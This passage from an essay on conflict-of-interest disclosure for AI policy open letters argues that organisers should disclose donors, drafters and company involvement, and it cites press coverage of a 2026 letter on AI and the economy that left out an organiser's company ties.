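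A general disclaimer isn't enough. Casper and colleagues quote a note later added to the policy article whose authors had undisclosed company ties. The note says the article reflects only the authors' personal views, which covers only the form's last question. Individual forms would add little where companies sign in their own names, as Axios reports Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI did with Nvidia's letter on open models, because readers can already see whose interests are involved.

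Organisers should meet a higher standard than signatories, whichever side they are on, because they choose the words and decide whom to approach. They should complete the form themselves, name their main donors and the people who drafted the text, and disclose whether any company employees helped with the draft or any company saw it before it was final. Company employees could reasonably leave the drafting to others and then sign.

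The July 2026 letter on AI and the economy shows how easily press coverage can omit an organiser's company ties. SiliconANGLE's *Prominent economists, tech executives call for new regulatory approach to AI* (2026) introduced Anton Korinek as one of four economics professors who organised the letter, while Silicon Canals counted him among the signatories from Anthropic. Readers of the first article would have taken him for an academic with no company role, yet he had helped decide what more than 200 other people were asked to sign.
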